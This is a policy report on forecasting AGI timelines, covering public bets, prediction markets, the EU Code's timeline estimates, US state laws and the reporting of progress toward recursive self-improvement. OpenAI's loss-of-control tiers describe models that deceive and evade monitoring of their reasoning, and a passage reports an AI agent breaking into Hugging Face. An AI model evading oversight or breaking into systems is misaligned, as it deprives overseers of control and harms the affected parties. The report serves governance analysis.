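People who bet against each other have to agree on rules, so their bets are useful models for interviewers. Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If he is wrong, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so losing only means that the other man chooses the charity.

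Someone who cared only about where the money went would take Brundage's side of the bet if they thought it had more than a 91% chance of winning. The 54 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put that chance at 17%. That gap is far more informative than a disagreement over whether AGI is "close". Marcus's own probability is unknown, and according to an update to the terms, readers should not infer it from the odds.

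An ordinary adult could do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two others, writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need an expert. The remaining four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of the books, screenplays or discoveries, which are the hardest to judge.

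The discovery task requires AI to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement, and the verdict could depend on whether the judges think a great mathematical proof fits that phrase. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and a great proof may not shift a paradigm. If the judges count such a proof and AI can also do the seven easier tasks, Brundage wins.

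The judges also have to decide what would have been possible, because a task counts if AI could have done it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody tried. This is fair to Brundage, since few companies have a reason to build an obituary writer, but the judges may have to rule on an experiment that nobody ran. The terms give them broad discretion and don't name them. After a mathematician raised concerns, the two men narrowed the mathematics task to translating 20 papers that rely only on results already in formal libraries, and all 20 translations must be correct. They published the change, so readers can decide whether it favoured either side.

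Readers also objected that a Nobel-calibre discovery is too strict a test of AGI. If they are right, AGI could arrive on time and Brundage could still lose. Hassabis would disagree, since his definition of AGI requires it to match Einstein.

Stricter criteria have the opposite weakness. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, the conditions include a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and a robot that unloads a dishwasher in less than 120% of the average human time. Almost anyone could judge whether a system met these conditions, but it could do so without being able to run an office.

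The simplest kind of bet has one judge. jessicata records a $1,000 bet over whether the mathematician Daniel Litt will say, on 31 December 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. The bet needs no definition of "interesting", because both sides trust Litt's taste. They would have a problem if he went to work for an AI company.

### Forecasting questions and markets

The Metaculus question on the bet takes its criteria from Marcus and Brundage, so if their judges never reach a verdict, the forecasters may have nothing to be scored against. Metaculus also has separate questions on individual tasks, which avoid some of this problem. Its forecasters gave a 99% chance that before 2030 AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, and a 90% chance that it would be able to translate proofs. Reporters can learn more from such questions than from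 a single date about which part of AGI people disagree on.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Several AGI markets pay out on a company's announcement. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed a 44% chance before 2030, but the contract pays out if OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI, and traders rely on OpenAI to verify the outcome. Reporting this as a 44% chance of AGI would be wrong. OpenAI has its own reasons to announce AGI early or late, so the price can move even if its models don't change.

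The wording of a company's announcement can also make a market hard to resolve. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* requires a company to state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and "near-AGI" doesn't count. Brockman's "I think we're there" contains none of those verbs, though most listeners would take it as a claim to have reached AGI. Altman's "basically have built AGI, or very close to it" would have been even harder to judge, because he withdrew it a few days later. A third market, on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, stood at 12% in early June 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that grades market rules, noted that this market relied on several sources and had no way to break a tie between them.

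According to Mantic, the creator of a market on Marcus's own predictions planned to settle it by "general consensus", admitted that this was not well defined, and promised not to bet. Journalists who grade forecasts could likewise avoid owning shares in the companies they grade.

### Will executives stop talking?

An executive who faces harder questions from one interviewer can go to another, which is a real risk for podcast hosts because they depend on famous guests. But companies need publicity to attract investors and staff, and Kantrowitz's experience suggests that they tolerate a fair amount of pressure. He confronted Altman with a contradiction in December 2025, and four months later OpenAI's president gave him a long interview. Journalists can reduce the risk by sending the five questions in advance and putting them to the head of every company, so that nobody feels singled out. They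 can score old statements even if executives refuse to be interviewed.

A more serious worry is that scoring will teach executives to say less. If reporters mock Amodei for missing a date and leave Zuckerberg alone because he never gave one, other executives will learn not to give dates. Reporters could counter this by publishing a yearly table of the dates by which each company sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI, with "asked, no answer" wherever an executive declined, so that readers would notice a refusal as easily as a missed date.

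Reporters also have to grade forecasts fairly. If they treat a 30% forecast that doesn't come true as a broken promise, or a well-explained change of date as a U-turn, executives will be right to stop giving numbers. Some executives may become vaguer even if the coverage is fair. Readers would lose useful information if Hassabis stopped giving ranges, but very little if people stopped saying that superintelligence is "in sight".

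## The EU's requirement that developers estimate when risk levels will be reached

Most of the large AI developers have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, each agreeing to estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. A company that signs has to explain its estimate and send it to a regulator, but it doesn't have to publish the dates. Since August 2026, the regulator has been able to demand documents and impose fines.

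### What Measure 1.1 asks for

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Code gives them a way to show that they do so. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and humans losing control of a model.

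Each signatory writes a framework that explains how it manages these risks. For each of the four risks, it has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one higher than its model has reached. Measure 1.1, point 2(c), requires the signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached.

Suppose a company has three risk tiers for cyberattacks and its best model is in the first. It must estimate when it will have a model in the second, but it needn't give a date for the third. If it later reaches the third, it has to add a fourth and estimate when it will reach that. The measure applies to models a company will "have", so it seems to cover those it keeps for internal use, which outsiders can't test.

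The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. An executive who says nobody can know when AGI will arrive may be right, but under the Code his company would still have to say what it doesn't know and how much that matters. Allowing a range is a weakness, because "between 2027 and 2035" would satisfy the wording, but nobody could score it without knowing how likely the company thought those years were.

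The rules on updates are stricter. A signatory must reassess its framework at least once a year after putting a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is out of date. It must record what changed, why and when each time it changes the framework. Demis Hassabis moved his AGI date by about four years during 2026 and gave only a general reason. If a signatory changed an estimate in its framework by that much, it would have to explain the change to the regulator.

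### How a good estimate could look

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has written a sample framework that developers can copy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its section "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" has blanks for the developer to fill in. The first two are for the probability of exceeding the current highest tier and the number of months within which this would happen. The next are for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, followed by the justification, the assumptions and the sources of uncertainty.

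In a hypothetical entry from December 2026, a developer might estimate a 70% chance of exceeding the current cyberattack tier within 12 months and give March 2027, August 2027 and June 2029 as percentiles for when that will happen. At the end of 2027, the regulator could score the 70% estimate against what happened. A good interviewer would ask an executive for the same three percentile dates.

METR also suggests tiers that are specific enough to forecast. A model reaches METR's tier for AI research if it can complete, half of the time, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of machine learning researchers. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours without help, so they probably fell short of the first condition. Anthropic says its models can complete 12-hour tasks half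 of the time, which would be enough if those tasks were realistic machine learning projects. Even a numerical tier therefore needs an agreed set of tasks.

The Code doesn't prescribe any of these tiers. In the November 2025 revision of its sample, which keeps the section on timelines, METR wrote that the document wasn't state of the art and didn't represent what it would recommend if there were no regulation. The sample is useful mainly for showing that a company can meet the requirement in about half a page per risk.

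### How close OpenAI's tiers come to AGI

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), the public summary of the framework it wrote for the EU. The document also serves as OpenAI's safety document under California's law. It defines three tiers for loss of control, each combining skill with an ability to evade oversight.

| OpenAI's tier | Skill | Evading oversight | Closest level of AGI in Morris and colleagues |
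|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable at complex tasks with many steps, but below expert humans | Deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting | Unclear |
| 2 | Broadly equal to an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably avoids detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning | "Expert" |
| 3 | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, for extended periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion | Between "Exceptional" and superintelligence |

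Tier 3, the top tier, describes a model "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects". That is a higher standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, though the charter isn't limited to complex projects. A date for reaching Tier 3 would be close to a forecast of superintelligence, and one for Tier 2 would be close to a forecast of AGI under several current definitions, although OpenAI allows a Tier 2 model to have relative strengths and weaknesses.

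The EU's requirement covers levels of risk, however, and a system could qualify as AGI without reaching a higher one. OpenAI's descriptions of its loss-of-control tiers above Tier 1 seem to require both skill and stealth. If OpenAI built a system that did most jobs better than people but whose reasoning anyone could monitor, the system might be AGI under the company's charter and still be in Tier 1. A company could therefore, without contradicting itself, tell investors that AGI was a year away and tell the EU that its next loss-of-control tier was five years away.

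OpenAI also owes the EU a date only for its next tier, and the public framework doesn't say which tier its models have reached.

The tiers are also hard to measure, although the Code requires them to be measurable. It is unclear what counts as a complex project or how long an extended period is. OpenAI writes that it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment". It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. That is sensible for safety, but it makes forecasts ambiguous. "We will reach Tier 2 by 2028" might mean that a model will have the abilities by then, or that OpenAI will no longer be able to rule them out, which could happen years earlier.

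OpenAI can also change the tiers. It says that its tiers for loss of control, except those for risks from AI improving itself, are exploratory and may change substantially. It promises to publish a record of any material change to the framework within 30 days. Outsiders would then know that a tier had changed, but not whether the change had saved OpenAI from missing an estimate.

OpenAI's public framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release addresses this risk better than testing before release. That may be true, but the Code lets companies do without tiers only for risks outside the four it names, and manipulation is one of those four. Measure 1.1 requires dates only for risks that have tiers, so a company that defines none for a risk never has to estimate when that risk will become more serious.

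OpenAI's public framework contains no dates and doesn't mention making any estimates. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the full version may contain a probability distribution for every tier. The Code requires companies to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It also lets them remove sensitive commercial information.

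Commercial secrecy is a weak reason for OpenAI to withhold all the dates, because it could publish them and keep only the justifications secret. The Code doesn't prevent another signatory from doing this first.

### Who has signed and who sees the estimates

By April 2026, 28 organisations had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies that the safety chapter doesn't affect, because it applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed there would be about five to 15 such providers.

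Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so the duty to estimate dates applies to it too. Musk predicted in January 2026 that AGI would arrive by the end of the year. If his company's framework gives a much later date for a tier of similar difficulty, the EU's regulator can notice the difference, but his audience can't. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta hasn't signed any of the chapters. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it hasn't promised to estimate dates.

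The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Signatories must give it their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and do the same with every update. They must also send it a report on each model before putting the model on the market, including an outline of how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how their more advanced models may differ from the current ones. The AI Office can compare this outline with the estimated dates. If a company expects to reach the next tier in 2030 but describes a model for next spring that seems to reach it already, one of the two documents is wrong.

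Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. According to the introduction to the safety chapter, the Office will also understand information about future developments and business activities as "subject to change". A company that estimates its models will reach a risk level in 2028 therefore does not break the Code merely because they reach it in 2027 or 2031.

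This protection is reasonable, because companies that could be fined for wrong estimates would give ranges so wide that they couldn't miss. But "subject to change" only allows a company to revise its estimate later, not to send the AI Office a date that its own researchers didn't believe at the time.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the Commission's new powers: it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order a company to correct a problem (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission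 can also restrict a model's access to the market.

A missing estimate wouldn't automatically lead to a fine, because the voluntary Code requires the estimate but the Act sets the fines. The European Commission would have to argue that a company without estimates had failed to assess its risks as the Act requires. For signatories, though, the Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. A natural first step for the AI Office would be to ask a signatory for its estimates.

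A dishonest estimate might be riskier for the company than a missing one. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that when the Commission formally requests information, it must warn the company that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can bring fines. Suppose the AI Office asked a company for its current estimate and the company answered "10% by the end of 2028", while the figure in its board papers was 60%. That answer could be misleading even if the company's models still had not reached the tier in 2029. The threat of a fine makes an estimate given to the AI Office more believable than one given in an interview, as long as the AI Office has some chance of discovering the board papers.

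The AI Office has set up a tool through which whistleblowers can report violations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). An employee who had seen both numbers could use it. The article also reports that the office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser, and that 60 independent experts will support its enforcement. The office needed the help, judging by a July 2025 warning from the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter. They said it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier of AI and consider what they meant for the office's work, and they recommended a special foresight unit. Without people who do this work, the office might not know how to use the forecasts it receives, even if they are good.

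Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents some of the providers. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The other asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq doesn't list timeline estimates among the subjects. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, although its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

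Timelines may not be an early priority for the AI Office. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the parliamentarian Brando Benifei complained that the EU learned of it from a company's blog post. The office has good reason to deal with such incidents before it checks forecasts. It also faces political pressure. Soares reports that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, and that the AI Office plans a "constructive dialogue" with AI companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Asking a company for an estimate it has already promised would be an easy way to start, and much less provocative than a fine.

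### Pooling the companies' forecasts

The Code lets signatories base their estimates partly on joint forecasts. In March 2026, the taskforce in which they meet the AI Office discussed having the companies pool anonymous forecasts once or twice a year. When the taskforce met again on 17 July, it discussed the monitoring of released models, copyright and when a company may take more risk because a competitor has done so, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). CADE mentions no decision on pooled forecasts. Such a decision would matter because, as Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) argues, meetings of this kind show, long before anyone pays a fine, which reading of the Code will prevail.

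Pooling forecasts anonymously would probably make companies more candid. A company that expects a dangerous capability within a year may not want to attach its name to that forecast, since it might alarm customers, attract regulators or tell rivals that it is ahead. It would risk much less in an anonymous pool. The AI Office could also publish the combined forecast, so the public would learn what people with access to unreleased models expect. Panels of outsiders lack that access, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated how fast AI would progress in 2026.

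A pooled forecast also tends to be more accurate than the individual forecasts in it. Suppose five companies estimate the chance that any of them will reach a certain capability by the end of 2028, and their estimates are 10%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 80%. The average is 36%. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Forecast | Score if the capability arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The pool's 36% | 0.41 | 0.13 |
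| Average of the five separate scores | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| A company that said 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| The company that said 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The pool beats the average of the separate scores by 0.08 whatever happens. This isn't a coincidence. If q is a company's forecast, o the outcome (1 or 0) and m the average forecast, then

average of (q − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (q − m)²

The last term measures how much the companies disagree, and it can't be negative. A minister planning for 2028 who doesn't know which company to trust would therefore do better to use the pool than to pick a company at random.

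But the pooled estimate wouldn't show which company deserved trust. If the capability arrived, two of the five would have been badly wrong and one nearly right, and the published 36% would hide this. A company could also submit a careless number, because nobody would hold it responsible. And 36% looks like mild doubt, when three companies thought the capability unlikely and two thought it likely. The AI Office should at least publish the spread of estimates, although with so few companies, readers might guess which one had said 80%.

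The companies' estimates are also hard to pool because each company defines its own risk tiers. "When will you exceed your highest tier?" is a different question for each of them, so an average of their answers would mean very little. The companies would first have to agree on a common capability, perhaps completing something like METR's eight-hour research projects. This shared definition might be the most valuable result of the exercise, because the companies could then use it in their individual frameworks.

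A pooled forecast can't replace the individual ones, because Measure 1.1 requires each company to estimate when it will have a more dangerous model, not when the industry will on average. If the AI Office accepted the average instead, it would lose the only forecasts it could trace to a particular company and compare with what happened. It would do better to collect named forecasts, publish only the pool at first, and release each company's number once the forecast date has passed, when the number would have little commercial value. Companies would be somewhat less candid than if they stayed anonymous forever, but they would have a reason to think before answering.

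### What a revised Code could change

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time. A company that withdrew would lose the simpler way of showing that it complies with the Act and would attract attention, so companies probably won't leave over a few estimated dates. They might leave if the AI Office started publishing forecasts they had submitted in confidence. Any rule on publication should therefore cover only estimates submitted after it takes effect.

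The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Small changes would make Measure 1.1 much more useful. The Code could require a probability with every range, define one tier for automated AI research that all signatories share, and ask for a date for the highest tier as well as the next one. But the companies would have to sign the new version, and they could refuse.

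Anyone can ask now, before the review, whether signatories have kept their existing promise. A journalist could ask each signatory whether the framework it gave the AI Office contains an estimate for loss of control, and whether that estimate includes a probability. A company can answer both questions yes or no without revealing a trade secret. Members of the European Parliament could ask the Commission how many of the frameworks it has received contain such estimates, and the answer would reveal nothing about any single company.

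## What US law requires and what legislators can demand

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have promised the EU estimates of when their models will become more dangerous, but no US law requires such estimates. Three states have passed closely related laws on frontier developers. Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could demand answers about AGI under existing law.

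### What the three state laws ask for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, served as a model for New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law more closely. All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

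| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Forecast or milestone date | No | No | No |
| Report on risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
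| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Each state law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which they consider a model's capabilities dangerous. The EU's Code calls for similar thresholds, along with an estimate of when the company expects to cross the next one. The state laws don't require that estimate.

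They also define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A system that could do every office job without hurting anyone would be AGI by most definitions but would pose no catastrophic risk under SB 53.

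The reports on internal use are the most promising source of information about timelines, because the company that builds a model capable of AI research will probably be the first to use it. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. But the summaries describe risks rather than dates, and the public can't obtain them under any of the three laws. New York's regulator may share them with other government bodies, so a congressional committee could ask the regulator for them.

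### Misleading statements, whistleblowers and audits

The ban on misleading statements covers some forecasts. Suppose tests show that a company's unreleased model can evade the company's monitoring, and the chief executive says on a podcast that none of its models will be able to do this for three years. He has misled the public about a catastrophic risk, and a state attorney general could sue. If he instead predicts AGI by 2029 to impress investors while privately expecting it in 2040, the state laws don't apply. They also exempt any statement a company made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

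A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That is a reasonable worry about interviews, where nobody has to raise the subject, but a large developer still has to publish its framework and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

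An employee who knows that the company's private forecast differs from its public one has limited protection. In California and Illinois, special whistleblower protection covers only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that their information reveals a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law, and they may take it to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Neither law mentions journalists. A finance manager who saw a 2035 date for AGI in a budget would not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

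Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, an independent auditor will check every year whether each large developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. The section bans misleading statements, so the auditor should examine what a company has said about catastrophic risk. But the section doesn't cover general claims about progress, so if OpenAI declares in March 2028 that it has built an automated researcher, the auditor won't have to check whether that is true.

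### Two ways to get dates under the existing laws

A company could legally bind itself to publish forecasts by promising to do so in its framework. All three laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and a developer that doesn't can be fined. If Anthropic promised in its framework to publish, every six months, the probability of reaching its next risk threshold, it would have to do so. It could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Customers or investors could ask for such a clause now.

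New York could also require more information. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the new office that administers the law consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would serve safety and transparency. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office". It would be hard to connect a rule requiring companies to give a date for AGI to the act's purpose. The office would have a better case for asking how much of a company's research is done by AI systems and how often people intervene, because companies already have to manage the risks of using their models internally.

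### What Congress can ask

Any member of Congress can write to a company, and although the company can ignore the letter, a reply can be useful. In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. Sam Altman soon wrote publicly that the company would give at least 20% to safety efforts across the whole organisation. The original commitment, made in 2023, was for research on controlling superintelligence, so his answer showed that OpenAI was now counting more kinds of work towards the 20%.

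Congressional committees can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and documents, as long as the inquiry serves a legislative purpose. Defying a subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the full House or Senate has to vote to refer the case, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Anyone who knowingly makes an important false statement to a congressional investigation faces up to five years in prison, even if they were not under oath.

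That penalty does little to discipline forecasts. An executive who tells a committee "I expect AGI by 2029" has lied only if he doesn't expect it, and prosecutors would need evidence of what he believed. A committee gets more from the threat of prosecution if it asks about things that have already happened:

| Question about the future | Question about a fact |
|---|---|
| When will you have AGI? | What is the latest estimate your board has seen, and whose definition did it use? |
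| Is recursive self-improvement close? | What share of last quarter's finished research projects did AI carry out from start to finish? |
| Will you meet your 2028 target? | What probability did your research managers give it in their last written review? |

Two Anthropic executives have given Congress forecasts with dates. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal that extrapolating from the systems of the day suggested a substantial risk that AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. The capability was narrow enough to follow up, though "substantial" is not a probability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help with biological weapons. That gave senators something specific to ask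 about, although the forecast was still open because the company had not established that the model could give that help.

In June 2025, answering questions from the House select committee on competition with China, Jack Clark said that Anthropic expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months and truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. His forecast included a date but no way to check whether it had come true, since "transformative" can describe a chatbot or a system that replaces most workers. Clark also called for federal rules, but the exchange did not produce them. A week later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, though there were many other reasons for that vote, and California passed SB 53 that September. The committee could recall Clark in January 2027, read his answer back to him and ask which system he had in mind.

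### What the FTC can ask

Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC can order companies to file special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. A similar order could require companies to hand over every written forecast of AI capabilities they had given their boards or investors since 2025. The FTC isn't allowed to publish trade secrets, but it could report, without naming companies, how far the private forecasts differed from the public ones.

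The FTC also enforces a rule against deception, which covers claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It has applied the rule to exaggerated claims about AI products. DoNotPay advertised a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. By the same reasoning, a developer that sells a model as equal to human professionals should have test results to support the claim.

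A date for AGI is much harder to challenge, since few people buy a chatbot subscription in December 2026 because of what another model may do in 2029. "Welcome to the AGI era" is probably too vague to be legally deceptive. Investors are the people most likely to rely on such statements, and securities law protects them.

The present administration may not want to use these powers. When the White House presented an executive order and an industry accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Congressional committees can ask questions without the president's permission, but a majority that supports him may not want to.

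### The Pentagon's own forecast

Congress has ordered one official study of when AGI might arrive, and it assigned the work to the Pentagon rather than to AI companies. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the relevant part of the defence act passed in December 2025, which required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse, over several time horizons, the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could enable AGI. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and propose a policy for systems that approach or achieve it.

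Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes forecasting AI development as one of the committee's main purposes. Senator Mike Rounds's earlier bill, *S. 2604* (2025), would have named the committee the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final act dropped AGI from the name but kept it in the committee's duties. The act defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee will have to choose a definition.

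The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The section gives the committee no power to demand forecasts from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also doesn't require the report to include probabilities, though members of Congress could ask for them before the deadline. If the Pentagon gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a defined capability, the obvious next step would be to ask the companies whether they agreed.

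### Reporting measured progress instead of dates

A law could avoid many of the problems with forecasts by making companies report what their systems can already do. For example, each developer might run its best internal model on a fixed set of research tasks every quarter and report how long the tasks would take a person, how often the model succeeded and how often someone helped it. An auditor could check these figures immediately, whereas a forecast for 2030 can't be scored until then.

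Outsiders could then make their own forecasts. Suppose a company reports that its agents complete eight-hour research tasks half the time, and that the length of task they can complete at that rate has been doubling every six months. A two-month project takes a person about 320 working hours, which is 40 times as long, or 5.3 doublings away. If the trend continued, the agents would reach it in 32 months. If the length doubled every four months, they would reach it in 21 months. Trends can break, and a company may know about a coming breakthrough that past results don't show, so the measurements can't fully replace the company's own forecast. But a legislator could use them to ask why that forecast differed from the trend.

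OpenAI has proposed a system along these lines for recursive self-improvement (RSI). Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, would give the main responsibility to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models for companies that volunteer. CAISI would certify outside assessors and develop ways to measure RSI. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI, the assessors would periodically evaluate them, and CAISI would use the results to advise policymakers. OpenAI admits that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards RSI.

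In September Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* lists "shared measures for tracking progress toward recursive self-improvement" (RSI) among the provisions a federal law should include, though he wrote that fully autonomous RSI was not happening. Anthropic has pledged to publish data on RSI, but a pledge lets a company choose which figures to publish and when to stop, so a legal duty would be better.

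OpenAI has argued for public tracking of RSI, but its blueprint would only require companies to publish reports on how they "responsibly track progress towards RSI", with trade secrets removed. Companies would send the measurements themselves to CAISI, and the blueprint doesn't say that CAISI should publish them. A reader might therefore learn that OpenAI counts how often people intervene in its agents' work, but not see the figures. The blueprint also doesn't ask for forecasts.

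CAISI would have limited power. Once it had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to publish the findings and their response, which would put some pressure on them, but a company could respond to a bad evaluation with a public statement and leave the model unchanged.

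The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. A single national law would be simpler, and OpenAI wants it to include yearly audits like those in Illinois. But New York could lose its power to demand more information, and no one would yet know whether CAISI was getting useful figures from the companies. Congress could avoid this by letting states keep their reporting rules until CAISI has published its first measurements of RSI.

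### Why the numbers need an outside check

A company's disclosures can't be trusted without an audit when the company chooses what to count and benefits from the result. OpenAI, for example, measures its research agents' success rates with its own AI classifier. It can report every number accurately and still mislead readers by leaving out the tasks on which its agents did badly.

OpenAI's blueprint partly meets this objection, because certified assessors would examine the RSI measurements. But its yearly audits would check whether a company had followed safety rules, and an auditor doesn't need to rerun any tasks to confirm that a company published a report on time. The assessors would have to choose a random sample of tasks themselves and inspect the full records for the RSI figures to be trustworthy.

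METR's October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic shows how much access can matter. Seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

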